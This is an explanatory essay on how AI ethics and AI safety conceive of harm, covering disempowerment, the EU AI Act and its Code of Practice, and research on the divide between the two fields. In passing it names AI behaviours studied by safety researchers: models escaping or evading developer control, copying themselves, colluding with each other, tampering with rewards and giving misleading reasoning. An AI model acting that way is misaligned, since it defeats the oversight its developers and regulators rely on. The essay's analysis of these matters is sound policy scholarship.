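Political philosophers have an older account of what it means to lack power. In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit defended the view that freedom is non-domination, meaning that nobody has unchecked power to interfere in one's life. An enslaved person with a kind master may go years without a beating or even an order, but is still unfree because the master could change his mind tomorrow and nobody could stop him.

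Domination can therefore exist where Sharma and colleagues would find no situational disempowerment. Suppose a chatbot gives a woman accurate information and helps her act on her own values for ten years, until she can hardly manage without it. She is not situationally disempowered, but if the company can change the chatbot whenever it likes and she has no real alternative, she depends on the company's goodwill. Sharma and colleagues accept that even a prisoner can be empowered in their sense, by understanding the situation and acting on their own values within it. This is a reasonable way to limit a study of transcripts, but it leaves out the power that others hold over a person.

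Pettit's account is closer to that of Kulveit and colleagues. A government that doesn't need its citizens' work can ignore them if it chooses, because it doesn't have to reckon with a general strike. The accounts differ in that Pettit defines domination as subjection to somebody's will, whereas in gradual disempowerment every manager and minister may be responding to competition that none of them controls, as in other cases of structural risk. Philosophers disagree over whether such a system can dominate anyone.

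### Whose power is at stake

Kulveit and colleagues write about the influence of "humans" and say in a footnote that they are not arguing about whether present institutions are just. But many groups have never had much of the influence that humanity is supposed to lose. Swiss women could not vote in federal elections until 1971. Data labellers in Nairobi have little say over the companies whose models they help to build. They might reasonably ask whether it matters if control of those companies passes from shareholders to machines.

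Losing power is not always bad. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales uses "power" to mean roughly whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of goal, and raises the case of a cruel dictator who loses it. Few people would regret that loss. A measure that added up everyone's power would count the dictator's fall as a loss, at least before including what his subjects gained.

A good reply on behalf of Kulveit and colleagues is that people without formal power have often relied on somebody needing their work or their money. In 1955 most Black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, could not vote, but they made up most of the city's bus passengers. When they refused to ride, the bus company lost much of its income. A court ruling ended segregation on the buses, but the boycott let people without votes put pressure on the city for over a year. If AI made workers and customers dispensable,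 people with only their labour to withhold would lose their leverage first, while the rich might keep their shares and their lawyers for some time.

### Whether the loss must be permanent

Suppose AI administrators kept everyone healthy and prosperous, and nobody could overrule them. Someone who cares only about effects would have no complaint while the arrangement worked, but would worry that nobody could correct it if it went wrong. Kulveit and colleagues call it an enormous loss of human potential even when it works, because people could no longer direct resources towards goals they had chosen. On the counterfactual account, the arrangement harms people only if having a say is itself part of a good life, or if the administrators eventually fail them.

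Having a say plausibly matters in itself, since few adults would want a guardian who made every decision for them, however wisely. But people also defer to doctors and pilots without feeling diminished. Sharma and colleagues allow for this by treating deference as a problem only when it distorts someone's beliefs, judgements or actions. Pettit's account suggests asking instead whether the person can withdraw. That test would distinguish a patient, who can get a second opinion, from people governed by the administrators, whom nobody could dismiss.

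An existential catastrophe must be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, hold that handing decisions to AI is existentially significant only if humanity permanently loses meaningful influence over its future and has no realistic way to regain it. An ethics researcher can object to harms that fall short of this. The false accusations of welfare fraud in the Netherlands were a serious injustice, even though Dutch voters could still change their government.

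The two sides agree more on what to protect. People can check whether the means of reversing a loss still exist, even though they can't observe that the loss is permanent while it is happening. For example, they can check whether an election still changes policy, whether an agency could replace its AI supplier, and whether any staff still know how to do the work. Pettit would want the same safeguards against domination today. Both sides can therefore use "disempowerment" when deciding what to protect, but a claim that AI disempowers people means little unless it specifies which people and what they can no longer do.

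### From individual conversations to institutions

Sharma and colleagues suggest how individual disempowerment might affect institutions. Before people have to compete with fully autonomous AI, they will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants. If these teams win because they are faster, even though their work reflects human values less well, economically and culturally important work will gradually drift away from those values.

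Existing data are not enough to test this. Sharma and colleagues examined conversations one at a time and could not track users across them. Kulveit and colleagues propose measures for whole societies, such as AI's share of GDP, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of legislation. Neither kind of measure predicts the other, because millions of people could send messages they regret to former partners without weakening any government ministry, and a parliament could stop responding to voters even if they had never used a chatbot.

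A public consultation would allow researchers to study both levels together. They could record what people think of a proposed law, give a random half of them an AI drafting tool, and compare each person's comments with their recorded views. This would show whether the tool distorts what people say. If each agency then had a randomly chosen date to start using AI to process comments, researchers could also test whether its decisions followed the public's recorded views less closely after that date.

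The claim about leverage needs different evidence. A fall in workers' share of national income would be a warning, but weaker unions or monopolies could also cause it. Comparing what strikes achieve in similar firms before and after they automate would provide stronger evidence. If workers in heavily automated firms still won concessions as large as before, the central mechanism in *Gradual Disempowerment* would look much weaker.

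## Fundamental rights and systemic risk in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, covers both refused loans and models that escape human control. It bans some practices, such as building facial recognition databases by scraping photographs from the internet. It sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include AI that assesses people's credit or sorts job applicants, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. It sets separate requirements for the most capable general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, if they pose "systemic risk". These three parts of the Act all refer to fundamental rights, meaning those in the EU's Charter, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination.

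### Risk as probability and severity

The European Commission's online edition of the Act defines risk in *Article 3* as a "combination" of the likelihood and severity of harm. The definition comes almost unchanged from the EU's general rules on consumer product safety, which the European Union Agency for Railways' *Risk* quotes. Article 3 defines 67 other terms, but not "harm".

This is close to probability times magnitude, but a "combination" need not be a multiplication. A regulator who used Kaplan and Garrick's whole curve would also comply.

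Article 9 applies the definition to high-risk systems. The text published by the Council of the EU requires developers to identify known and foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, and to reduce them until the remaining risk is "judged to be acceptable". Engineers are used to this standard, since no brake works every time. It is stranger to apply it to rights, because a bank that announced an acceptable level of racial discrimination would invite legal trouble.

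Article 7 sets out the criteria the Commission must consider before adding a new use of AI to the high-risk list. They include how intense the harm would be, whether it could reach many people or fall disproportionately on one group, whether people can opt out, and how much power the system's user has over them. A safety researcher would recognise the criteria on intensity and reach, an ethics researcher would recognise all but intensity, and Pettit would recognise those on opting out and power. Another criterion is whether people can easily reverse the result, and under the article damage to health, safety or rights never counts as easily reversible. A wrongly refused loan therefore doesn't count as easily reversible, even if the bank could approve it the next day.

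### What counts as a serious incident

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of four results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

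Under the AI Act's definition of a "serious incident", damage to health, infrastructure, property or the environment has to be serious, but an infringement of rights does not. A literal reading would cover a single loan refused because of the applicant's ethnicity but exclude a minor injury such as a broken finger.

The Act's definition of an "incident" would not cover most production harms. The turbines in Memphis pollute the air when everything is working as planned, and no malfunction caused the violent passages that Sama's staff labelled. Even if both had happened in Europe, neither would clearly count as an incident.

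### Fundamental rights impact assessments

*Article 27* of the EU AI Act requires some organisations to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. *Recital 96* gives education, healthcare and housing as examples of public services.

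The organisation must describe how and how often it will use the system, which groups the system is likely to affect, and what specific harm they might suffer. It must also explain how people will oversee the system and what it will do if the harm occurs, including how those affected can complain. It must then notify the national authority of the results.

The bank in the earlier example would have to do all this. It would probably need to identify applicants from the minority neighbourhood as an affected group, and it would need a plan for handling the woman's complaint. Like much ethics research, the assessment starts with the question of who bears the harm. But Article 27 does not require a disparity metric or set a limit on acceptable harm.

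The Act does not require most private employers to assess how a hiring system affects fundamental rights. If the companies that bought pymetrics' software had used it in the EU, few would have had to make such an assessment, although the developer would still have had to manage the software's risks under Article 9. An assessment by each employer could also miss the main problem with a shared hiring model, which is that many employers may reject the same people, because no single employer can see whom the others reject.

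### A ban that depends on method and result

Article 5(1)(a) prohibits certain manipulative AI. According to *Prohibited practices*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the ban applies only if someone markets or uses an AI system that deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, and if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reports that the Commission's guidelines also require a plausible causal chain linking the technique to the changed behaviour and that behaviour to the harm.

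The ban therefore requires both process harm and outcome harm. It does not cover a chatbot that frightens a smoker into quitting, or one whose honest advice loses an investor money. The article also refers to a decision that the person "would not have otherwise taken", which implies a counterfactual baseline like the one in Richens and colleagues' definition.

Small losses to many people are harder to classify. Suppose an app tricks a million users into paying €2 each for something they did not want. No user has suffered significant harm, but together they have lost €2 million. The article mentions harm to a "group of persons", so a regulator could argue for adding up the losses. The company could reply that trivial losses do not add up to significant harm, as someone who sides with Jones against the football audience might say.

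Article 5(1)(b) bans AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. It also requires that the AI cause significant harm or be likely to, but it does not require a manipulative technique. It might cover a companion chatbot that keeps an isolated 14-year-old up every night, even if the chatbot never says anything false.

Other bans in Article 5 have no harm condition and treat the practice itself as a wrong. For example, an employer may not use AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, and cannot defend itself by showing that the workers were no worse off.

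### Whether a rights violation has a magnitude

If risk always combines probability with severity, a risk to a right must include how severe the violation would be. Legal scholars disagree about whether violations of rights can be measured this way.

Robert Alexy, a German legal philosopher, thinks they can. European courts usually test a restriction on a right by asking whether it is proportionate to what it achieves. In *A Theory of Constitutional Rights*, Alexy defends this kind of balancing, and in later work he grades each side as light, moderate or serious, with values of 1, 2 and 4. A court then multiplies each value by the reliability of the evidence: 1 if the effect is certain, ½ if it is plausible and ¼ if it is not evidently false. (The full formula also gives each right a weight in the abstract, which one can ignore if the rights are equally important.)

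Suppose police cameras would seriously interfere with privacy (4) and moderately improve security (2). If both effects are certain, privacy outweighs security by 4 to 2. If the interference with privacy is only plausible, its value falls to 4 × ½ = 2, and the two are equal. Discounting the interference in this way is very similar to calculating an expected loss.

The American philosopher Ronald Dworkin took the opposite view in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). He described rights as trumps, meaning that someone who has a right may insist on it even if overriding it would make the community as a whole better off. In *Proportionality: An Assault on Human Rights?* (2009), Stavros Tsakyrakis argues that balancing assumes a common scale for values that have none, and that it lets judges avoid moral argument by appearing to measure those values. On this view, a company can't make up for discriminating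 against one applicant by serving a thousand others better.

European law draws on both views. The Charter allows proportionate limits on most rights, but no limit may destroy a right's "essence", and the prohibition of torture has no exceptions. The AI Act also combines the two views. Before police scan a crowd with live facial recognition, Article 5(2) requires them to consider the "seriousness, probability and scale" of the consequences for everyone's rights, along with the harm that might follow if they did not use it. The Act bans emotion recognition at work without requiring such an assessment in each case.

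The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because whether someone violated a right and how severely they did so are separate questions. If false matches lead police to jail one suspect for a year and another overnight, the first has suffered far more, although both may have been wronged. Regulators need such comparisons to decide which case to take first. But Dworkin's side is right that low severity doesn't make a violation acceptable, and applying Article 9's product-safety language to rights risks treating minor violations as if they were.

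The Act's definition of risk also leaves open how to calculate the probability of harm. Suppose a bank's biased model lowers the scores of all 1,000 loan applicants from a neighbourhood, and this pushes 50 of them below the cut-off. An analyst who counts lost loans would put each applicant's risk of harm at 5%. A lawyer could argue that the bank treated all 1,000 unequally, so the probability of a violation was 100%.

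### Systemic risk

Article 3(65) defines systemic risk by three conditions. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must significantly affect the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable damage to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. And it must be able to spread at scale along the chain of companies that build on the model.

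The European Commission presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. The Commission is reviewing this threshold. Developers of such models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

Recital 110, an explanatory passage in the Act, gives examples that both research communities would recognise. It mentions chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves and "unintended issues of control". It also mentions harmful bias and discrimination, disinformation, and threats to privacy. It does not mention human extinction, and the largest event it describes is a chain reaction that could affect an entire city, field of activity or community.

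### The dispute over the third draft

The Act leaves the details to codes of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of the code for general-purpose models, and invited companies, researchers and civil society groups to comment. The experts responsible for safety included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Three of the four working groups in the third draft (European Commission, 2025) dealt with systemic risk: one with assessing it, one with technical precautions and one with governance.

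Earlier drafts included large-scale discrimination among the risks that every company had to assess. The third draft, published in March 2025, moved it to a list of additional risks that companies could consider, together with other risks to fundamental rights.

Civil society groups, including the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, objected that this made the protection of rights optional. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act also complained to the Commission, arguing that a voluntary code should not narrow a law that Parliament and the member states had agreed on.

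The best legal argument for the drafters' change is that the Act requires a systemic risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities. Small, old models discriminate too, including COMPAS and many simpler programs, but only very capable models could give much help to someone designing a pathogen. A practical argument is that a developer often can't know whether its model will screen tenants or write recipes, so the company that deploys it is better placed to test for discrimination. The rules on high-risk systems already apply to many such uses.

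The critics also have good arguments from the Act's text. Article 3(65) names fundamental rights, and Recital 110 lists discrimination alongside weapons and loss of control. Some bias may be linked to capability, since Hofmann and colleagues found that larger models had more hidden prejudice against African American English. A flaw in one widely used model could reach thousands of products, each too minor to count as high-risk. For example, a bank or employer might never assess an email assistant that marks a dialect as unprofessional.

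### Five types of risk and four specified risks

The final safety chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), came out on 10 July 2025, about two months after the Act's deadline. It is a compromise. According to ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, companies must draw up a list of possible systemic risks from five types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society. They must also pay particular attention to four specified risks:

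- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- offensive cyber capabilities
- harmful manipulation

Companies that sign must always assess the four specified risks. They must now also consider fundamental rights, but they decide whether a given threat to rights counts as systemic. A company could list dialect bias, conclude that it is not specific to the most capable models, and assess it no further. It would have to assess the risk of biological weapons even if it thought the danger remote.

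The four specified risks resemble those covered by the companies' safety frameworks. Three come from the part of AI safety concerned with catastrophe, while the fourth, manipulation, concerns both AI ethics and AI safety. Including manipulation affects OpenAI, which had dropped persuasion from its own framework three months earlier but then signed the Code. Meta refused to sign. The Code is voluntary, but under Article 55 a company that doesn't follow it must show the Commission that it complies with the Act by other adequate means.

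### How fast companies must report

The Code sets deadlines for a company's first report of a serious incident, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved. BCLP, a law firm, summarises the two shortest deadlines.

| What happened | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, such as theft of the model | 5 days |
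| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Infringement of fundamental rights, or serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days |

These deadlines seem to reflect how much harm a quick warning could still prevent. Nobody can reverse a death, but engineers may be able to contain a failing power grid if they hear about it on the first day. The deadlines do not rank harms by how bad they are, since a stolen model has a shorter deadline than a death.

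By that reasoning, some rights infringements deserve a shorter deadline. Suppose a biased model wrongly refuses 20 applicants a day because of their ethnicity. If it stays in use until the report is due, it will wrongly refuse 40 people under a two-day deadline and 300 under a 15-day one.

Like the Code of Practice, the Act's rules for high-risk systems set deadlines of two, ten and 15 days for reporting serious incidents. But under Article 73 of the Act, the two-day limit covers "widespread infringements" as well as failures of critical infrastructure. An infringement is widespread if, for example, the same operator harms people's collective interests in at least three member states at once. The Code has no equivalent rule for the general-purpose models most likely to operate across the whole EU.

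The two reporting systems also have separate guidance. In September 2025 the European Commission (2025) published draft guidance on Article 73 that explicitly excluded incidents involving general-purpose models with systemic risk.

### The Digital Omnibus

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Most duties for high-risk systems had been due to apply from August 2026, but the technical standards needed for compliance were late, and so were the national bodies meant to check it. According to the regulation's preamble, these delays had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

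According to AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator, the EU AI Act's rules for stand-alone high-risk uses, such as credit scoring and hiring, will apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. The rules for AI in regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The delays therefore affect protections for physical safety as well as rights.

The Omnibus left the duties for general-purpose models in place. According to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, the Commission's AI Office can enforce them from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for existing ones. As of December 2026, a developer that fails to assess whether its new model could help with biological weapons can face enforcement under the Act, while a bank that has not assessed its credit model's effect on minorities has another year to do so. The bank must still obey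 EU discrimination and data protection law. But the delay weakens the practical argument for the third draft, which relied on the high-risk rules to deal with discrimination.

The Omnibus also added protections for individuals. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has prohibited AI that makes sexual abuse material involving children, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems designed for this purpose and systems that foreseeably and reproducibly produce such images because their developers did not take reasonable precautions.

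The preamble describes intimate images made without consent as sexual violence and abuse in themselves. The ban on them is stricter than the ban on manipulation because it does not depend on proof that a particular victim suffered significant harm. A fake image can therefore count as harm even if the person it depicts never finds out, much as a demeaning portrayal can on Crawford's account. Probability matters only in judging a developer's precautions, which must prevent such images or sufficiently reduce the chance that the system will generate them.

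Another change should help researchers measure disparities. An auditor can't compare a model's error rates for two ethnic groups without knowing who belongs to which, but EU law tightly restricts the use of data on ethnicity, health and religion. The Act already allowed developers of high-risk systems to use such data to find and correct bias, if strictly necessary. The Omnibus extended this permission to organisations that use those systems, and to developers and users of other AI systems and models.

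### One statute, two regimes

The Act puts both conceptions of harm into one vocabulary but mostly assigns them to separate regimes.

| | High-risk systems | Models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| What brings a system under the rules | Its intended use | Its capabilities |
| Who has the main duties | The developer and the organisation that uses it | The developer |
| Who enforces them | Mostly national authorities | The AI Office |
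| How rights are protected | Risk management and, for some users, an impact assessment | The developer considers rights when it identifies systemic risks |
| When the main duties apply | December 2027 or August 2028 | Already in force |

This division makes sense because a national regulator can inspect a bank's lending records but would struggle to test whether a model could evade its developer's controls. The AI Office could hire people to run such tests, but it would be poorly suited to handling an individual borrower's complaint about a rejected loan. The EU's division of the work is fairly close to Yudkowsky's view that fair loans and human survival are different problems that need different names.

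Some provisions connect the two regimes. The definition of systemic risk includes effects on fundamental rights, and both regimes use the same definition of a serious incident. The Omnibus also gives the AI Office sole responsibility for many AI systems when the same company or group develops both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on, with exceptions where a specialised regulator is in charge. If a company used its own model in a hiring tool, the AI Office could examine the model for dangerous capabilities and the tool for discrimination. If a bank built a loan system on another company's model, the national authority would normally supervise the bank and the AI Office would supervise the model.

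The division works badly for harm that starts in a model but appears only across many uses, such as the dialect bias that Törnberg found in 19 models. Each developer can decide that the bias is not a systemic risk, and each user can treat its own share of the harm as minor. A statute that fully joined the conceptions of harm would require somebody to add up the effect across all these uses and check which groups it fell on.

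### What enforcement would reveal

The Code's wording does not settle how much effect the duty to consider fundamental rights will have. That will first become clear if a company dismisses discrimination as a systemic risk in a few lines and the AI Office has to respond. If the Office accepts this without asking for evidence, the final text will differ little in practice from the third draft. If it demands tests like those of Hofmann and colleagues, developers will have to treat bias as a property of their models and not only as their customers' problem.

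Incident reports will show how regulators understand severity. Under the literal definition, companies should report even single infringements of rights, which could produce thousands of reports about loans and job applications for every report of a death. An overwhelmed regulator would probably look for a minimum size of harm, and then have to decide whether to measure it by the number of victims, how badly each suffered, or how unequally the harm was distributed.

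Impact assessments will be easier to evaluate. From December 2027, researchers could check whether banks' refusals of qualified minority applicants fell after their first assessments, and whether they fell more than at lenders that use no AI. They could also count how often an assessment led a bank to change or abandon a model, because if almost none did, Article 27 would mainly have produced paperwork.

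## What each conception overlooks, and whether one crowds out the other

The EU AI Act mostly assigns oversight of discrimination and loss of control to different authorities. AI ethics and AI safety researchers have informally divided their work in a similar way, through the topics and co-authors they choose, so each group leaves some harms to the other. Many AI ethics researchers also accuse AI safety of taking attention and money needed to address present harms.

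### Topics that only one side studies

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared the titles and abstracts of 3,550 papers. For AI ethics, they used the 1,770 papers published at the FAccT and AIES conferences since 2018. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they combined 383 papers from an earlier review with 1,397 others, mostly from 35 laboratories and research groups. They used software to find the words and topics typical of each side, then drew up lists of risks and remedies. One of the two researchers read all the abstracts in random order and assigned up to three categories to each.

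| Almost only in ethics papers | Almost only in safety papers | In both |
|---|---|---|
| No way to appeal against an automated decision | AI systems that improve themselves | Models whose workings nobody can explain |
| Software that manages workers | AI agents that collude with each other | Unreliable benchmarks |
| Data collection without consent | Written reasoning that misrepresents how a model reached its answer | Weak governance |
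| Unequal effects of environmental damage | Tampering with the signal that rewards an AI agent | Malicious use |

Ethics papers also cover production harms in much more detail. Ethics researchers often involve the people a system affects in its design, which safety researchers almost never do. Safety researchers monitor models' written reasoning for signs of danger, a method ethics researchers have not taken up. Each group could use the other's methods. Monitoring a model's reasoning might reveal that it marks down tenants for their dialect, and public workshops could help settle how much harm counts as "severe", a word that Google's safety framework doesn't define.

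Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also measured how similar safety and ethics abstracts were in meaning. The two sets have grown more alike, mainly because safety papers have moved towards the average ethics paper. Safety researchers may be taking up more social questions, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may be making all abstracts sound alike. They also left out "sociotechnical AI safety", an approach that tries to combine the two fields, so their results may exaggerate the divide.

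For *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify the abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black or African-diaspora communities. Only 11% mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Silva draws on the Jamaican theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argues that Western thought treats the prosperous white man as the standard human being. In Silva's view, AI safety does something similar when it decides whose harm counts as catastrophe and whose as mere bias.

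Part of this result comes from how the papers were classified. Each paper got only one label, and the definition of ethics included discrimination, so a paper mainly about racial harm could hardly be labeled safety. That doesn't explain why so few safety papers mention race even in passing. Even safety researchers with no special interest in race have reason to study it, because the hidden dialect prejudice that Hofmann and colleagues measured remained after training on human feedback, a standard way to make models safer.

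### Who writes with whom

AI safety and AI ethics researchers also mostly write papers with others in their own field. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2026), Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 conference papers, kept 6,442 on safety or ethics, and mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 people who had written at least two of them. In this network, 83.1% of ties joined authors within one field. Chains of up to five co-authorships connected only 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs of researchers, compared with the 21.5% expected if the field labels were assigned at random.

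Roytburg and Miller also stress that few people connect the two fields. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between them. But the figure was still 53% when they shuffled the labels, so most of this concentration arises because a few people in the network write with many others. About half of the 4,564 authors had also published work that matched keywords from both fields, which doesn't suggest that the fields are closed to each other.

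### Harms that give nobody a claim

Companies also overlook some harms. In the United States, a listed company must tell investors about any risk a reasonable investor would consider important. *Whose Risks Count?*, the study of 1,901 AI incidents, compares each incident with what the companies involved told the Securities and Exchange Commission before and after it. The study sorts both the incidents and the warnings into 24 types of risk and checks whether the types match.

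The filings disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as crashes, false output and security breaches, but for only 2% of social system harms, such as disinformation, mass surveillance and concentration of power. The 67% is a lenient count, because a vague sentence about AI errors could count as a match. In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, a type of risk that Google's owner, Alphabet, had disclosed in its filings. The same month, changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%, a type of risk that Alphabet's filings did not mention before or after.

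The study's explanation is that companies disclose harms that could cost them money. A person injured by a self-driving car can sue, and a borrower who suffers discrimination can complain to a regulator. But if disinformation damages an election, millions of voters share the loss and hardly any of them has an individual legal claim, so the company doesn't have to pay for the harm, even if it is enormous. This explanation is plausible but unproven, since the researchers had data on the filings but not on the costs. It also fits the results for fraud. Companies had not disclosed the type of risk in 42% of fraud incidents, perhaps because American law largely shields platforms from liability for what scammers post on them.

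Companies' disclosures can also change quickly. Before 2024, companies had failed to disclose the type of risk in 85% of incidents involving representational harm, compared with 3% since then. Over the same periods, the figure for social system harms fell only from 99% to 96%. The study can't establish whether new laws, the release of ChatGPT or something else caused the change.

Harms without a claimant are a problem for both conceptions. Comparisons between groups miss losses that everyone shares equally. Calculations of expected loss can easily include these losses, but lawsuits and investors can't be relied on to prevent them. Extinction is the extreme case, since everyone bears the same risk beforehand and nobody is left to sue afterwards. *Whose Risks Count?* suggests that public authorities make such harms expensive, for instance through fines. That could work for disinformation because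 it recurs. For extinction, the authorities would have to penalise the risk itself, as the EU can now do when a developer fails to assess the danger of losing control of a model.

### How talk of extinction might crowd out present harms

The charge that talk of extinction distracts from present harms could be true even if everyone still cares about those harms. A government agency employs only so many people who understand machine learning, a foundation has a limited budget, and a legislature passes few technology laws in a year. If warnings of extinction lead these institutions to concentrate on biological weapons, nobody may be free to examine tenant-screening software.

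Existential risk has gained money and political attention. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) mentions more than $600 million received by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the subject, and the summit Britain's prime minister called in 2023. Bristow and colleagues report complaints that safety advocates have been better at recruiting students and placing sympathetic people in influential positions. One draft of the EU's code for general-purpose models made risks to fundamental rights optional, as critics of AI safety might have predicted.

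Companies may also prefer to focus on the risks of future models, since a rule about those models costs them less than a rule about the products they sell now. According to Silva, their safety frameworks then influence which tests researchers build and which research gets funded. Most of the frameworks set no threshold for discrimination. Silva names two exceptions: Nvidia's covers "unlawful discrimination at scale", and Cohere's covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use.

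### Experiments on public opinion

The best evidence against the charge concerns public opinion. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans but including 1,500 Britons. Some participants read five news headlines and their opening text about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated AI's possible effects.

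On a five-point scale, the headlines about extinction raised people's estimates of AI's ability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Estimates of its ability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the 0.12 increase was statistically uncertain. Participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones regardless of what they had read.

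One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The effect was not quite statistically significant after correcting for the many hypotheses tested, and it disappeared in the larger third experiment. Hoes and Gilardi reasonably conclude that they have no consistent evidence of distraction.

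Extinction may not be the most effective subject for campaigners. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health, whereas messages about extinction have not produced lasting public engagement.

These experiments can't show what institutions do. Participants can rate every danger highly, but an official who hires a biosecurity expert has one fewer post for an expert on discrimination. Reading five headlines once is also very different from years of summits, grants and job advertisements. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on the risks of treating AI as human, accepts that the experiments count against a simple effect on individuals, but argues that they leave open what happens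 to political agendas, funding, expertise and regulation.

### The argument premise by premise

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the distraction argument from articles and interviews. According to its first premise, talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- Technology executives dominate the policy debate and argue for self-regulation.
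- Companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
- Politicians concentrate on laws about future AI.

The other premise is that these effects distract from the harm AI does today. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

Swoboda and colleagues find little support for the argument. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to 2023, but the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear of extinction. Executives had political influence long before this debate, and industries such as tobacco used theirs to play down risks rather than exaggerate them. In 2024 California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. Swoboda and colleagues concede that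 some trade-offs are real. For example, a developer worried about bias might focus on cleaning the training data, which might do little to prevent extinction.

One author works at the Future of Life Institute, though the reasoning can be judged on its merits. Its main weakness is that the four effects leave out the strongest version of the charge, which concerns what research foundations choose to fund and which field talented graduates enter. The examples from California and Washington show that politicians still act on present harms, but they don't show how much more politicians might have done if nobody had mentioned extinction.

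### Whether the pool of attention is fixed

*On the Troubled Relation Between AI Ethics and AI Safety* (Häggström, 2026) attributes the conflict between the two fields mostly to misunderstandings. The chapter's 2024 draft contrasts two models of the attention and resources available to them. In one, the pool is fixed, so one field can gain only what the other loses. In the other, worry about extinction makes people take the effects of AI more seriously in general, so the pool grows and ethics may gain too.

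Suppose ethics gets $60 million of a $100 million funding pool, and its share then falls from 60% to 40%. It loses $20 million if the pool stays the same size, but it still gets $60 million if the pool grows to $150 million, and more if the pool grows further. People who complain about a falling share and people who point to a rising total can therefore both be right.

By Silva's count, safety research rose from 0.5% of accepted conference papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, while ethics research stayed between 5% and 7%. The conferences accepted nearly three times as many papers in 2025 as in 2020, so the number of ethics papers at least doubled. Crowding out did not shrink ethics research, but it may have slowed its growth, since some of the new safety researchers might otherwise have studied ethics.

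Häggström cites other early evidence that the total pool of interest and resources is growing. Interest in AI ethics and resources for it rose in 2023 after two widely reported open letters about the dangers of advanced AI. In an experiment, people who had read about AI safety became more supportive of work on problems in AI ethics. Häggström does not call this evidence conclusive, and the release of GPT-4 that spring would have drawn attention to every kind of AI risk even without the letters.

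Häggström, whose research is mostly on the safety side, also observes that calls for the other field to be quiet come overwhelmingly from ethics researchers. Safety researchers have less reason to make such calls if their funding is growing faster, so this asymmetry doesn't show who is right. Critics also sometimes make their opponents sound more dismissive than they are. Silva quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, as saying that superhuman AI is a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination. The quotation stops before Hinton adds that these problems "need to be confronted urgently".

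Häggström would like the two fields to join forces against "accelerationists", who want companies to develop AI with as little regulation as possible. That makes sense for laws that both fields want, such as a duty to let outsiders test models. But a foundation would still have to decide how to divide its grants between the two fields.

### What budgets and laws could show

*Regulating AI* (2026) examines reports on AI by committees in American states. Of these reports, 44% discussed misinformation and many discussed bias, but none discussed the risk that AI might pursue goals of its own. Concern about extinction does not seem to have taken over the agenda in these states, though national politics may differ.

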